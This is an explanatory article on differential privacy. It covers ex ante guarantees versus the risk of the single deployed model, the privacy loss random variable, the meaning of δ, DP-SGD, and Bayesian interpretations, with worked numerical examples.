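# What a guarantee about randomized training says about the one model that is deployed

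## What does a guarantee about randomized training promise?

A program trains a machine learning model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, until the model does well on a collection of examples. Several parts of this process are random, so a developer who trains twice on the same data usually ends up with two different models.

Theorists have proved many guarantees about randomized training. A guarantee may bound the probability that training produces a bad model, or the average error over all the models it could produce, and theorists can prove it before training begins. The most developed results concern differential privacy, a limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one person's data. Cynthia Dwork and three co-authors introduced it in 2006. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census, and companies such as Google and Apple have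 deployed models trained with it.

The guarantee covers the whole range of models that training could have produced, but a developer usually deploys only one. The people who use that model, or whose records were used to train it, want to know about that model in particular.

### Training as a random draw

Most neural networks start from random weights and are trained in small steps. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction to move the weights to reduce the error on that batch) and moves the weights. The program shuffles the examples, so the batches differ from run to run. It often alters the examples at random too, for instance by flipping images, and some methods switch off random parts of the network at each step. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists all of these sources of randomness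 and adds one that developers tend to overlook, the low-level software that runs the arithmetic on graphics processors.

A developer can control most of this randomness with a seed, the number that starts the program's random number generator, because the same seed gives the same "random" choices. In experiments in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), fixing the seeds for initial weights, data order and image alterations was enough to produce the same network every time.

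Fixing the random seed does not always make training repeatable. A graphics processor performs many additions at once, and because computers round after each addition, the order in which partial sums arrive can change the last digits. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that every difference between runs could be removed on an ordinary processor, but on a graphics processor the weights diverged within 100 steps even with everything else held constant. Summers and Dinneen note that this kind of randomness has no seed. In the library they tested, it can only be switched off, which reduces speed by about 15 percent. The randomness matters because training amplifies tiny differences. When they changed one initial weight by the smallest amount the number format allows, the final models varied nearly as much as they did under all the other sources of randomness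 together.

Private training has one more source, noise that the developer adds on purpose.

Mathematicians treat training as a single random function. If D is the dataset and M is the entire procedure that turns data into a finished model, then M(D) is a random model. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) use this notation in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* and note that in machine learning the outcome is typically the weights of a trained model. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) likewise describes Pr(M(D) = o) as the probability that training produces the model o. Each run shows only one model drawn from the distribution of M(D), and for a large model, a second run just to see another draw is usually too expensive.

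### Differential privacy

Two datasets are neighbors if they differ in one person's record. Authors vary in the details: Pillutla and colleagues replace one record with another by default, while Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, add or remove one. A procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbors D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

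Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

S can be any set of models one might worry about. Suppose it contains every model that correctly completes a certain woman's phone number when someone types her name. Training on data without her record might still yield such a model in 1 run out of 1,000, perhaps because the number appears elsewhere in the data. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, adding her record can raise that chance to at most e/1,000, or about 2.7 in 1,000. Because this limit is relative, differential privacy does nothing to hide her number if 9 models in 10 would have given it out anyway.

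The ε therefore bounds a ratio of probabilities, and δ is an extra allowance. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy, and every output that is possible with her record is also possible without it. A positive δ relaxes this requirement. Introductions often describe δ as the probability that something goes wrong. The blogger Ted calls this a shortcut in *The privacy loss random variable*, because some outputs exceed the ε limit slightly and others exceed it enormously.

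The meaning of the inequality depends on what the probability ranges over, as an old survey technique shows. A respondent flips a coin in private. On tails she answers an embarrassing question truthfully; on heads she flips again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. If the true answer is yes, she reports yes with probability 3/4, and if it is no, with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the technique satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = ln 3, about 1.1. The probabilities are over the coin flips alone, with her true answer held fixed.

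Likewise, in training we fix D and its neighbor D′, and take the probability over the procedure's own coin flips. The inequality must hold for every such pair, with no assumption about where the records came from or what an observer already knows. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) contrasts differential privacy, which is a property of the algorithm, with older methods of anonymization, which measured privacy as a property of the released table.

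A deterministic training procedure gets no useful guarantee. If it produces different models on two datasets, and we turn one dataset into the other by changing one record at a time, the model must change at some step. The datasets just before and after that step are neighbors, so anyone who knows that the real data is one of those two can tell which one it is from the model. A randomized procedure protects the data only while its random choices stay secret, because an observer who knows them can rerun training on both candidates and compare the results with the model.

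The standard algorithm for training neural networks under this definition is DP-SGD, a private version of ordinary stepwise training described in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016). Training starts from random weights, and each step uses a random sample of the data in which every example has the same small probability of being included. The algorithm computes a separate gradient for each sampled example and shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed length C to length C, so that no example can contribute more than C to the sum. It then adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ × C to the sum and updates the weights using the noisy average. Each step can reveal a little, so a method called the privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss over all steps and converts it into a single (ε, δ). With σ = 4, samples of 1 percent of the data,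 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, the total is ε ≈ 1.26. The best general theorem available before the accountant gives ε ≈ 9.34 for the same procedure. The reported ε is therefore an upper bound, and its size depends partly on how tight the accounting is.

Abadi and colleagues considered adding noise to the finished weights. But nobody has a tight measure of how much those weights depend on any one example, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. Adding noise at each training step avoids this problem, and it also determines which sources of randomness count toward the guarantee. The accountant counts the random choice of examples and the Gaussian noise. It does not count random initial weights or variation from graphics processors, although these also make the models differ from one another. In return, the guarantee holds even against an observer who has the weights, knows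 the training method and may control all the other records.

### Before and after the draw

An ex ante guarantee applies to the distribution of models that training could produce, before one is drawn. Ex post risk is the risk of the model that is actually drawn.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD over 100,000 steps and published for anyone to download. Its ex ante guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), not a person, so the guarantee for someone whose writing fills many sequences is weaker than these figures. Each copy of a repeated passage also counts as a separate unit.

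The developers also tested the released model for memorization. They gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. It never did, exactly or nearly, whereas every Gemma model in the comparison that Google had trained without differential privacy showed some memorization. The ε is equally valid for any other run of the same training procedure, while the extraction test covers only the weights that people can download and the one attack that the developers tried. Neither result replaces the other, especially since Hu and colleagues found that language models with the same (ε, δ) can differ greatly in how much they memorize.

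A deliberately bad procedure shows most clearly how much the ex ante and ex post views can differ. Suppose a program picks one record at random from a dataset of n people and publishes it in full. Sarwate and colleagues note that this satisfies differential privacy with δ = 1/n. In a dataset of 10,000 people, each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of complete exposure before the program runs. Afterwards, one person's record is public and the other 9,999 people have lost no privacy. Because the definition allows this, practitioners insist on a δ far below 1/n.

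The same gap opens for risks that have nothing to do with privacy. Imagine two procedures for training a model that answers requests. Under the uniform procedure, every model that could come out fails on 1 request in 10,000. Under the lottery procedure, 1 model in 10,000 fails on every request and the rest never fail. The average risk is

- uniform: 1 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000
- lottery: 1/10,000 × 1 + 9,999/10,000 × 0 = 1/10,000

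and a bound on the average risk is therefore no help in distinguishing them. For someone who sends a single request to a freshly trained model there is indeed nothing to distinguish, because the odds of a failure are the same.

The two procedures give different results when one model answers many requests. Over 10,000 requests, a model from the uniform procedure has about a 63 percent chance of failing at least once, and a user who can tolerate an occasional failure can plan for it. A model from the lottery procedure will almost certainly never fail, but if it does, it fails on all 10,000 requests. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, but the ex post risk of a model from the lottery procedure is either zero or one, never 1 in 10,000.

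Whether the average over training runs is the right number depends on how many runs someone relies on. An insurer that covers thousands of separately trained models spreads its risk over many runs, so the average is close to what matters to it. A hospital that installs one model relies on a single run, which may turn out better or worse than average. If every hospital in a country installs the same model, they all rely on that one run and share its outcome.

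Testing the drawn model can help a great deal. Under the lottery procedure, one correct answer is enough to show that the model is sound. Learning about the procedure by training more models is much harder, because a developer who trained 100 models this way would have a 99 percent chance of getting 100 perfect ones. Training 100 models is also a lot by the standards of the field. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, put the usual number at three to ten. After training with 100 seeds in each of 186 experiments, they concluded that a good average can hide extreme outliers. Real training procedures presumably lie somewhere between the uniform case and the lottery, and the average alone does not show where.

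The developer has a bound proved before training and a model that anyone with access can inspect. What can we say about this model, given the bound and the random draw that produced it?

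## How much privacy can a single draw lose?

Every model that a private training procedure could produce has its own measure of how much it reveals about one person's record. Take two neighboring datasets, D and D′, and one possible output o. The privacy loss at o is

L(o) = ln( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] ),

the natural logarithm of how much more probable o is under D than under D′. For outputs that vary continuously, such as weights, probability densities take the place of the probabilities. If the loss is 0, both datasets would produce o equally often, and o does not help anyone tell them apart. If the loss is 1, o is e times (about 2.7 times) as probable under D. If the loss is negative, o is more probable under D′, so an observer who sees it will lean toward the wrong dataset. Ted describes the loss as the actual ε for one specific output.

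Before the draw, the output o is random, so the loss is too. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, defines the privacy loss random variable as the loss at an output drawn from M(D). When training ends, this variable has taken one value, the ex-post privacy loss of the released model. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, stress that each pair of neighbors has its own random variable. The same released model can therefore have a low loss for Alice and a high loss for Bob.

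### A noisy count

Suppose a clinic wants to publish how many patients in a small study carry a rare gene. The true count is 0. In the neighboring dataset D′, one patient's record differs, so the count is 1. The clinic adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2 to the count and publishes the result o, which may be negative or fractional.

Under D, the density of o is a bell curve centered on 0 and proportional to exp(−o²/8), where the 8 is 2 × 2². Under D′ the same curve is centered on 1 and proportional to exp(−(o − 1)²/8). The logarithm of the ratio is

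L(o) = ((o − 1)² − o²) / 8 = (1 − 2o) / 8.

Three possible draws show the range:

- **o = 0, a typical draw.** The loss is 0.125, and this output is 1.13 times as probable under D as under D′.
- **o = 4, a lucky draw.** The loss is −0.875. The output is 2.4 times as probable under D′, so it points an observer toward the wrong dataset.
- **o = −4, an unlucky draw.** The loss is 1.125, and the output is 3.1 times as probable under D.

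Outputs of −4 or lower turn up about once in 44 runs, as do outputs of 4 or higher.

The loss is normal because it is a straight-line function of o, which is normal. Since o has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the loss has mean 1/8 = 0.125 and standard deviation 2 × 2/8 = 0.5. Steinke proves more generally that if the two bell curves have centers a distance Δ apart and standard deviation σ, the loss has mean ρ = Δ²/(2σ²) and variance 2ρ. The mean is positive because D produced the output, and on average the evidence points toward D. In this example the loss is positive in about 60 percent of draws and negative in the rest, where the evidence points away from D.

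With Gaussian noise, the privacy loss has no upper limit. An output of −20 would have a loss of about 5.1, although the clinic would see an output that low less than once in 10²³ runs.

### A hundred steps of training

Training with DP-SGD is like publishing a long series of noisy sums, and the privacy loss of the series is the sum of the losses from the individual steps. The probability of the series is the probability of the first sum, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The ratio of this product under D to the same product under D′ is the product of the ratios at each step, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. The weights at step 50 depend on the noise in steps 1 to 49, but the losses still add because we compare D and D′ at each step given the same earlier sums.

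Suppose that training runs for 100 steps, each using the full dataset, with clipping length 1 and noise of standard deviation 20. Suppose also that D′ lacks one woman's record and that her clipped gradient has length 1 at every step. The loss at each step is then normal with mean 1/(2 × 20²) = 0.00125 and standard deviation 1/20 = 0.05. Over 100 steps, the means add up to 0.125 and the variances add up to 100 × 0.0025 = 0.25, so the total loss has standard deviation 0.5. The loss for the single count with noise of standard deviation 2 has the same distribution.

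Ten times as much noise therefore allows a hundred times as many steps for about the same privacy loss, because random variations in the loss partly cancel across steps. The total loss would reach about 10 if the loss at every step were two standard deviations above its mean, but the chance of that is around 10⁻¹⁶⁴.

If the woman's gradients are shorter than 1, her loss is smaller, so the normal distribution above is the worst case for this procedure. DP-SGD normally samples a random batch at each step, which changes the distribution of each step's loss, but the losses still add. Their sum is the loss to an observer who sees every noisy step. Someone who has only the final weights sees less, and the loss at those weights is much harder to calculate.

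### When luck cannot matter

Under pure differential privacy (δ = 0), the ex ante bound ε also limits the loss from every released model. Applying the definition to the set that contains only the output o gives Pr[M(D) = o] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) = o], which is the same as L(o) ≤ ε. This holds for every o that the procedure can produce. In the coin-flip survey, where ε = ln 3, a respondent's loss is either ln 3 or −ln 3.

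A developer can cap the privacy loss of every draw when releasing a count by adding Laplace noise. Laplace noise with standard deviation 2 gives pure differential privacy with ε ≈ 0.71, which means no draw has a loss above ε. With Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation, about 12 percent of draws do.

Because its loss has a ceiling, Laplace noise protects the unlucky patient better than Gaussian noise does, but it protects the typical patient slightly worse, even for a single count. In the clinic's example, half of the Laplace draws (every output below 0) have a loss of exactly 0.71, and the average loss is 0.20, compared with 0.125 for the Gaussian noise.

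A pure guarantee requires much more noise over a long training run than one that allows a positive δ. Steinke considers k releases with Laplace noise, each with a ceiling of ε/k, so the whole series has a ceiling of ε. The series reaches that ceiling only if all k noise values fall on the same side, which has a probability of 2^−k. For 100 releases that is less than 1 in 10³⁰, but a pure guarantee must still cover this case. The noise must therefore grow in proportion to the number of steps rather than its square root. To keep the ceiling at 0.71 over 100 steps, the clinic would need Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 200 at each step, ten times the Gaussian figure. This is a large part of why developers train neural networks with Gaussian noise and accept a positive δ.

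### What δ measures

Fix ε and look for the smallest δ that makes the definition true. For every set S of outputs, δ must be at least

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] − e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A single output o adds Pr[M(D) = o] × (1 − e^(ε − L(o))) to this difference. That amount is positive exactly when L(o) is greater than ε, so the worst possible S contains all the outputs whose loss exceeds ε and no others. Adding up their contributions gives

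δ(ε) = E[max(0, 1 − exp(ε − L))],

where E is the average over draws from M(D). The δ of the whole procedure is the largest such value over all pairs of neighbors.

For the clinic's count at ε = 1, the worst set contains every output below −3.5. Its probability is 4.01 percent under D and 1.22 percent under D′, so δ = 4.01% − e × 1.22%, or about 0.7 percent. Under D, the loss exceeds 1 with probability 4.01 percent, nearly six times δ, so δ is not the probability that the loss exceeds ε.

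Each draw with a loss L above ε counts toward δ with a weight of 1 − exp(ε − L), which is close to 0 when the loss is barely over the limit and close to 1 when it is far over. At ε = 1, an output of −4 has a weight of 12 percent, and an output of −8 has a weight of 68 percent. Only an infinite loss has a weight of 1.

Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi (2026), in *Information Leakage Envelopes*, say that δ is widely misread as a failure probability, especially in applied work. They show that δ is only a lower bound on the worst-case probability that the loss exceeds ε. A careful introduction by Canonne (2021), *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?*, presents δ as this probability in the main text. Canonne explains in a footnote that a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if its loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ, but that a procedure can be (ε, δ)-differentially private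 even if its loss exceeds ε with a higher probability than δ.

Probabilistic differential privacy is a seemingly simpler definition that limits the failure probability directly, requiring that the loss exceed ε with probability at most δ. But an observer can break this guarantee by discarding information. Kifer and colleagues demonstrate this with a survey like the one above. If a respondent whose true answer is yes goes through the coin-flip procedure twice, she reports two yeses with probability 9/16, about 56 percent, and the loss is then ln 9, about 2.2. Otherwise the loss is 0 or negative, so it exceeds 1 only when she reports two yeses. If the observer discards the second report, the loss is ln 3, about 1.1, whenever the first report is yes, which happens 75 percent of the time. The probability that the loss exceeds 1 has risen, even though an observer with less information cannot be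 a greater threat to her.

The same thing happens with the clinic's count. Suppose the clinic publishes only whether the noisy result was below −2.64. A yes groups mildly revealing outputs with very revealing ones, and the group as a whole has a loss of almost exactly 1. Its probability is about 9 percent, more than double the 4 percent for the full output. Kifer and colleagues propose a repaired definition, probabilistically bounded differential privacy, in which δ is the largest failure probability that any such processing can produce. For the clinic at ε = 1, it would be this 9 percent. Processing the output cannot increase the standard δ, which is 0.7 percent here. This is one reason the standard δ became the usual choice despite being hard to interpret.

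### How likely is a bad draw?

An (ε, δ) guarantee does limit the probability of a bad draw, but at a threshold somewhat higher than ε. Choose any ε′ greater than ε, let B be the set of outputs whose loss exceeds ε′, and let p be the probability that M(D) falls in B. Every output in B is more than e^ε′ times as probable under D as under D′, so the probability of B under D′ is at most p · e^(−ε′). Differential privacy then gives

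p ≤ e^ε · p · e^(−ε′) + δ,

and solving for p gives

P(L > ε′) ≤ δ / (1 − exp(ε − ε′)).

*Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a similar argument, and also bounds the probability that the loss is above ε′ or below −ε′. The two-sided bound is larger by a factor of 1 + e^(−ε′).

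Google's VaultGemma was trained with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. By the inequality, for any one training sequence, the probability that training would produce weights with a loss above 2.1 was at most about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, and the probability of a loss above 4 was at most 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. With a δ this small, a reader who treats 2.1 as the limit for a given sequence will almost certainly be right. The misreading of δ therefore does little harm here, but it would be serious for someone who relied on δ = 0.7 percent in the clinic's example.

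Each of these probabilities applies to a single sequence fixed in advance. For a model trained on a billion sequences, the inequality allows a privacy loss above 2.1 for about one of them.

As ε′ grows, the denominator approaches 1 and the bound falls toward δ but never below it. We therefore cannot conclude from a single (ε, δ) pair that a loss has probability less than δ, however extreme the loss is.

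### Same guarantee, different unlucky draws

The floor exists because some procedures do behave that badly. One variant of the program that publishes a random record instead publishes each record in the dataset with probability δ = 0.00001, independently of the others. If a woman's record stays unpublished, the output is equally probable whether or not the dataset holds her true record, so her loss is 0. If her record appears, the output would have been impossible without it, so her loss is infinite. The program satisfies (0, 0.00001)-differential privacy, and therefore (ε, 0.00001)-differential privacy for every ε > 0.

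The clinic's noisy count satisfies (2, 0.00001)-differential privacy, because its δ at ε = 2 is about 9.4 × 10⁻⁶. The pair (2, 0.00001) alone could describe either procedure. The table compares them for one person.

| ε | Noisy count: probability that the loss exceeds ε | Noisy count: δ(ε) | Record publisher: both quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹ | 5.2 × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10⁻² | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |
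| 2 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁵ |

The noisy count exceeds the loss limit of 2 more often than the record publisher does, but its loss then averages only about 2.1. The record publisher causes no privacy loss for nearly everyone and a total loss for the rest.

With a million records, the record publisher exposes 10 people on average, and the chance that it exposes at least one is 99.995 percent. Kifer and colleagues mention another procedure with the same guarantee, which publishes the entire dataset with probability δ and otherwise publishes nothing. It also exposes 10 people on average, but it exposes nobody in 99,999 runs out of 100,000 and everyone in the remaining run.

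If the data contains n people, either procedure exposes n × δ of them in expectation, so the rule that δ be far below 1/n keeps this number well below one. For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau used δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for a population of 331,449,281, so the record publisher would have exposed 0.03 people in expectation.

Canonne argues that catastrophic failures of this kind cannot really happen with the algorithms people use, even though the definition permits them. The Gaussian density is above zero everywhere, so with Gaussian noise any output that is possible under D is also possible under D′, and the loss is always finite. This covers DP-SGD, which adds Gaussian noise at every step.

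A finite loss can still be very large. If the clinic used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the typical loss would be 50, so the noise has to be large as well as Gaussian. Some private algorithms in use can also produce an infinite loss. Suppose a company publishes a list of search terms and includes a term only if a noisy count of its users passes a threshold. If only one man has ever typed a certain phrase, it can appear on the list only when his record is in the data. The company sets the threshold high enough that such a phrase very rarely appears, but when it does, his loss is infinite. Ted calls such outputs distinguishing events. A reader needs to know which algorithm produced a δ to tell whether it stands for a slightly higher loss or for total exposure.

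### What to publish besides one pair

A developer who uses Gaussian noise usually knows far more about the loss than a single (ε, δ) pair conveys. The noisy count satisfies every pair in the table's δ(ε) column and all those in between, which together form a curve. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a PhD thesis on differential privacy, notes that knowing the tightest such curve is equivalent to knowing the whole distribution of the privacy loss. Kifer and colleagues write that a single point on the curve reveals very little about the whole.

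The curve of δ against ε shows whether an infinite loss is possible. δ is always at least as large as the probability of an infinite loss, so a curve that falls to zero rules one out. For the noisy count, δ falls toward zero as ε grows, but for the record publisher it stays at 10⁻⁵ however large ε gets.

Developers can also publish a bound on the loss distribution in a more compact form. Rényi differential privacy limits the average of e^((α − 1)L) for a chosen number α > 1. This average is sensitive to large losses, and more so for larger α. The requirement is that it be at most e^((α − 1)τ) for some τ. Very large losses cannot then be common, or they would drive the average over the limit, and a standard inequality (Markov's) makes this precise:

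P(L > ε) ≤ e^((α − 1)(τ − ε)).

Concentrated differential privacy imposes such a limit for every α at once, with τ = ρα and a single parameter ρ. Picking the α that gives the best bound for each ε leads to the formula in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016):

P(L > ε) ≤ exp(−(ε − ρ)² / (4ρ)), for ε above ρ.

For the clinic, ρ = 0.125. The formula gives an upper bound of 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ on the probability of a loss above 3, whereas the pair (2, 0.00001) alone gives only 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. The true probability is 4.5 × 10⁻⁹, but the formula's bound keeps shrinking as the loss grows. No finite ρ fits the record publisher.

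A single (ε, δ) pair can make a privacy guarantee look much weaker than it is, as happened with the 2020 census. The Census Bureau analyzed its noise with concentrated differential privacy, then reported the result for its redistricting data as ε = 19.61 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Taken literally, an ε of 19.61 allows an output to be more than 300 million times as probable under D as under D′, and the figure prompted doubts about whether the data were protected at all. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) returns to the concentrated bound and considers a test that tries to tell D from D′ with a false alarm rate of at most 1 percent. The reported pair allows such a test to succeed almost always. The concentrated bound limits its success rate to at most about 70 percent, the same limit that pure differential privacy with ε ≈ 4.25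 would give.

That is still weak protection, and the limit rises to about 95 percent for a test with 5 percent false alarms. But the Census Bureau's noise did impose a limit all along.

Terada and colleagues add that a single (ε, δ) pair gives the developer some discretion. The same noisy count could be reported as ε = 1 or ε = 3, depending on which δ the clinic considers negligible, and a reader who looks only at ε might think these were different levels of protection. They also point out that the full curve is harder to read and compare than a single number. Publishing ρ avoids that difficulty, but ρ is not on the same scale as the ε values people already know.

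Experts do not weigh these parameters equally. In interviews for *We Need a Standard* (2025), which set out to design a privacy label, eight experts singled out ε as a key parameter, three stressed δ, and two emphasized alternative measures such as ρ. For a person whose record was in the data, ρ matters most when the draw was unlucky, because it limits how much privacy a bad draw can lose.

### Removing δ after training

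A developer who already has an output with an (ε, δ) guarantee can also convert it into one with a pure guarantee, using the method in *Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025). First, with a small probability ω, the algorithm replaces the output with a random point from a fixed region that contains all the possible outputs. Then it adds a little Laplace noise to every coordinate. The result satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter ε + ε′, where the developer chooses the extra allowance ε′, so every draw has a privacy loss of at most ε + ε′.

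The random replacement makes every point in the region possible under both datasets, so no output can reveal with certainty which dataset was used. The Laplace noise covers the remaining mismatch between the two distributions. Its size depends on δ through the factor (δ/2ω)^(1/d), where d is the number of coordinates. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and ω = 1 percent, the factor is 5 × 10⁻⁹ for a single published number, and the added noise is negligible. The factor rises to 0.15 for 10 numbers and to 0.99998 for a model with a million weights. For that model, the full formula, with ε′ = 1 and a ball as the region, requires noise in each weight thousands of times larger than the ball's diameter, which would destroy the model.

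The remedy is to start with a much smaller δ. For DP-SGD, Lin and colleagues recommend a δ that shrinks exponentially with d. With a million weights and a million records, this δ has about 19 million zeros after the decimal point. Gaussian noise has to grow with √(ln(1/δ)), so training would need roughly 1,400 times as much noise as at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. In the convex problems they analyze, the private model's error is proportional to √(d · ln(1/δ)) before purification and to d afterwards. No pure method can do better, except by logarithmic factors, so the extra error comes from requiring a pure guarantee, not from their algorithm.

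For small outputs, pure differential privacy can be as accurate as approximate differential privacy, or more accurate. Lin and colleagues call it a myth that pure differential privacy always gives less accurate results. They point out that for publishing private histograms, Laplace noise has a smaller variance than Gaussian noise at the same ε unless δ is too large to be meaningful.

Purification also shifts the harm of a rare bad draw from a person in the data, who would lose more privacy than ε suggests, to the developer, who with probability ω gets a random point instead of a trained model. The developer cannot then publish the original output, because the pure guarantee depends on releasing the random point whenever it is drawn.

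## What does the guarantee mean once the output has been seen?

An observer who reads a released output already has some opinion about the data, and the output changes it. Suppose he has narrowed the data down to two neighboring datasets, D and D′. His odds on D are the probability he gives D divided by the probability he gives D′, so if he thinks both equally likely, his odds are 1. Bayes' rule gives his odds after he sees the output o:

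odds after = odds before × Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] = odds before × exp(L(o)).

The privacy loss is therefore the logarithm of the factor by which the output multiplies the observer's odds on D. In the clinic's noisy count, an output of −4 multiplies those odds by 3.1, which raises the observer's probability for D from 50 percent to 75 percent. An output of 4 lowers it from 50 percent to 29 percent, even though D is the true dataset.

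With pure differential privacy at ε = 1, seeing any output multiplies an observer's odds by a factor between 1/e and e (about 2.7). He can therefore end up nearly certain only if he was close to certain already. An observer who starts at 50 percent can end up between 27 and 73 percent. One who starts at 1 percent can reach at most 2.7 percent, and one who starts at 90 percent can reach at most 96 percent.

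Statisticians call the multiplier a Bayes factor. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) credits Ilya Mironov with interpreting Rényi differential privacy as a bound on an average of powers of the Bayes factor.

With a positive δ, the limit on the odds holds for most outputs and can fail for some. An observer who is 50 percent sure that a given sequence was in VaultGemma's training data would become 89 percent sure if the privacy loss were 2.1. The chance that training would produce weights with a larger loss was at most about 1.2 in a billion.

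The limit can fail for some outputs, which Sørensen and colleagues call the bad region. They simulated how often an observer's beliefs move past the limit. The observer knows every participant but one and wants to find out whether that last person took part. With Gaussian noise, across a wide range of settings, the limit failed several orders of magnitude less often than their theoretical bound allows.

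### Learning about people outside the data

Few observers know every record except one. When an observer knows less, it is harder to say what a release has revealed about a particular woman.

We can compare an attacker's beliefs about a person's record before the release (the prior) with their beliefs after it (the posterior). In *Congenial Differential Privacy under Mandated Disclosure*, Gong and Meng (2020) prove that under pure differential privacy, no output changes the probability the attacker gives to any value of that record by more than a factor of e^ε. Their proof works if the attacker already knows the other records or believes this one is independent of them.

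Because people resemble each other, an output can change an observer's beliefs about someone even if that person's record did not affect it. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives the example of a health insurer that knows nothing about smoking and lung disease until it reads a clinical study. It then raises the premiums of all smokers, including Alice, whether or not she took part. The insurer's beliefs about Alice have changed a great deal, but not because of her record. Kifer and colleagues make the same point with a large American cancer study that ended in 1972. A chain smoker born later cannot have been in the study, but people now rate her risk of cancer higher because of it.

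If every change in an observer's beliefs counted as a privacy breach, no useful release would be safe. Kasiviswanathan and Smith cite proofs that no procedure can release useful information and also keep every possible observer's posterior close to their prior.

They therefore compare the observer's posterior after seeing the output with the posterior he would have reached from the same output if the procedure had not used Alice's record. In the insurer's case the two are nearly the same because, even without Alice's record, the study would have shown that smoking is dangerous. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) surveys bounds based on both comparisons.

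The posterior-to-posterior comparison requires deciding what "without her record" means. Kasiviswanathan and Smith replace the record with a fixed default value. Kifer and colleagues replace it with a random draw from the distribution the observer would infer for her record if he knew everyone else's, so the replacement contains only what her community reveals about her.

With this choice, pure differential privacy keeps the ratio of the two posteriors between e^−ε and e^ε for every output and every prior. Using the default record instead gives a weaker limit of e^2ε. At ε = 1, the limits are about 2.7 and 7.4.

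### Semantic privacy

Kasiviswanathan and Smith call their version of the guarantee semantic privacy. They measure the gap between the two posteriors as the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to the same event, a number between 0 and 1. A procedure is ε-semantically private if this gap is at most ε for every prior, every output and every person. They prove that ε-differential privacy keeps the gap at or below e^ε − 1. This bound is 0.105 for ε = 0.1, but for ε above about 0.69 it exceeds 1 and so does not limit the gap.

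For a positive δ they allow the gap to be larger on a few outputs. If a procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy on n records and δ < (1 − e^−ε)²/n, then with probability at least 1 − δ′ the gap is at most ε′ for all n people at once, where

ε′ = e^3ε − 1 + 2√(nδ) and δ′ = 4√(nδ).

For small ε, the condition on δ is roughly δ < ε²/n.

The beliefs stay close with probability at least 1 − δ′, not 1 − δ, and δ′ can be far larger than δ. With a million people, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, δ′ is 0.04 and ε′ is 0.37. This means that with probability at least 96 percent, no one's record changes the observer's probability for anything by more than 37 percentage points. To bring δ′ down to 1 in 10,000, the developer would need a δ of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Once ε reaches 0.23, ε′ exceeds 1 whatever δ is, and a probability can't change by more than 1 anyway. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound for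 VaultGemma or most other private models.

The formulas include n, the number of people, because the guarantee covers everyone at once. The program that publishes one random person's record always exposes somebody, and its δ of 1/n does not meet the condition for any ε.

The result for positive δ also assumes that the real data is drawn from the observer's prior. Kifer and colleagues adapt an example by Cynthia Dwork and Frank McSherry to show why this assumption is needed. A dataset holds 100 people, all Hispanic, including a woman called Jessie. An observer is wrongly sure that the other 99 are not Hispanic and gives Jessie a 1 percent chance of being Hispanic. The agency publishes the number of Hispanic people plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and the result is 101.3.

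The observer thinks the true count is 0 or 1. An output of 101.3 is extremely improbable in both cases, but it is e^100.8 times more likely if the count is 1, so he becomes practically certain that Jessie is Hispanic. Without her record, his probability that she is Hispanic would have stayed at 1 percent.

The privacy loss was modest. Changing Jessie's record would change the true count from 100 to 99, and an output of 101.3 has a privacy loss of 1.8 for that pair of counts. An observer who knew the other 99 records would have raised his estimate from 1 percent to 6 percent. Kifer and colleagues call the larger jump a perceived breach, and say that such an improbable output should have led the observer to question his prior. Pure differential privacy rules out even perceived breaches.

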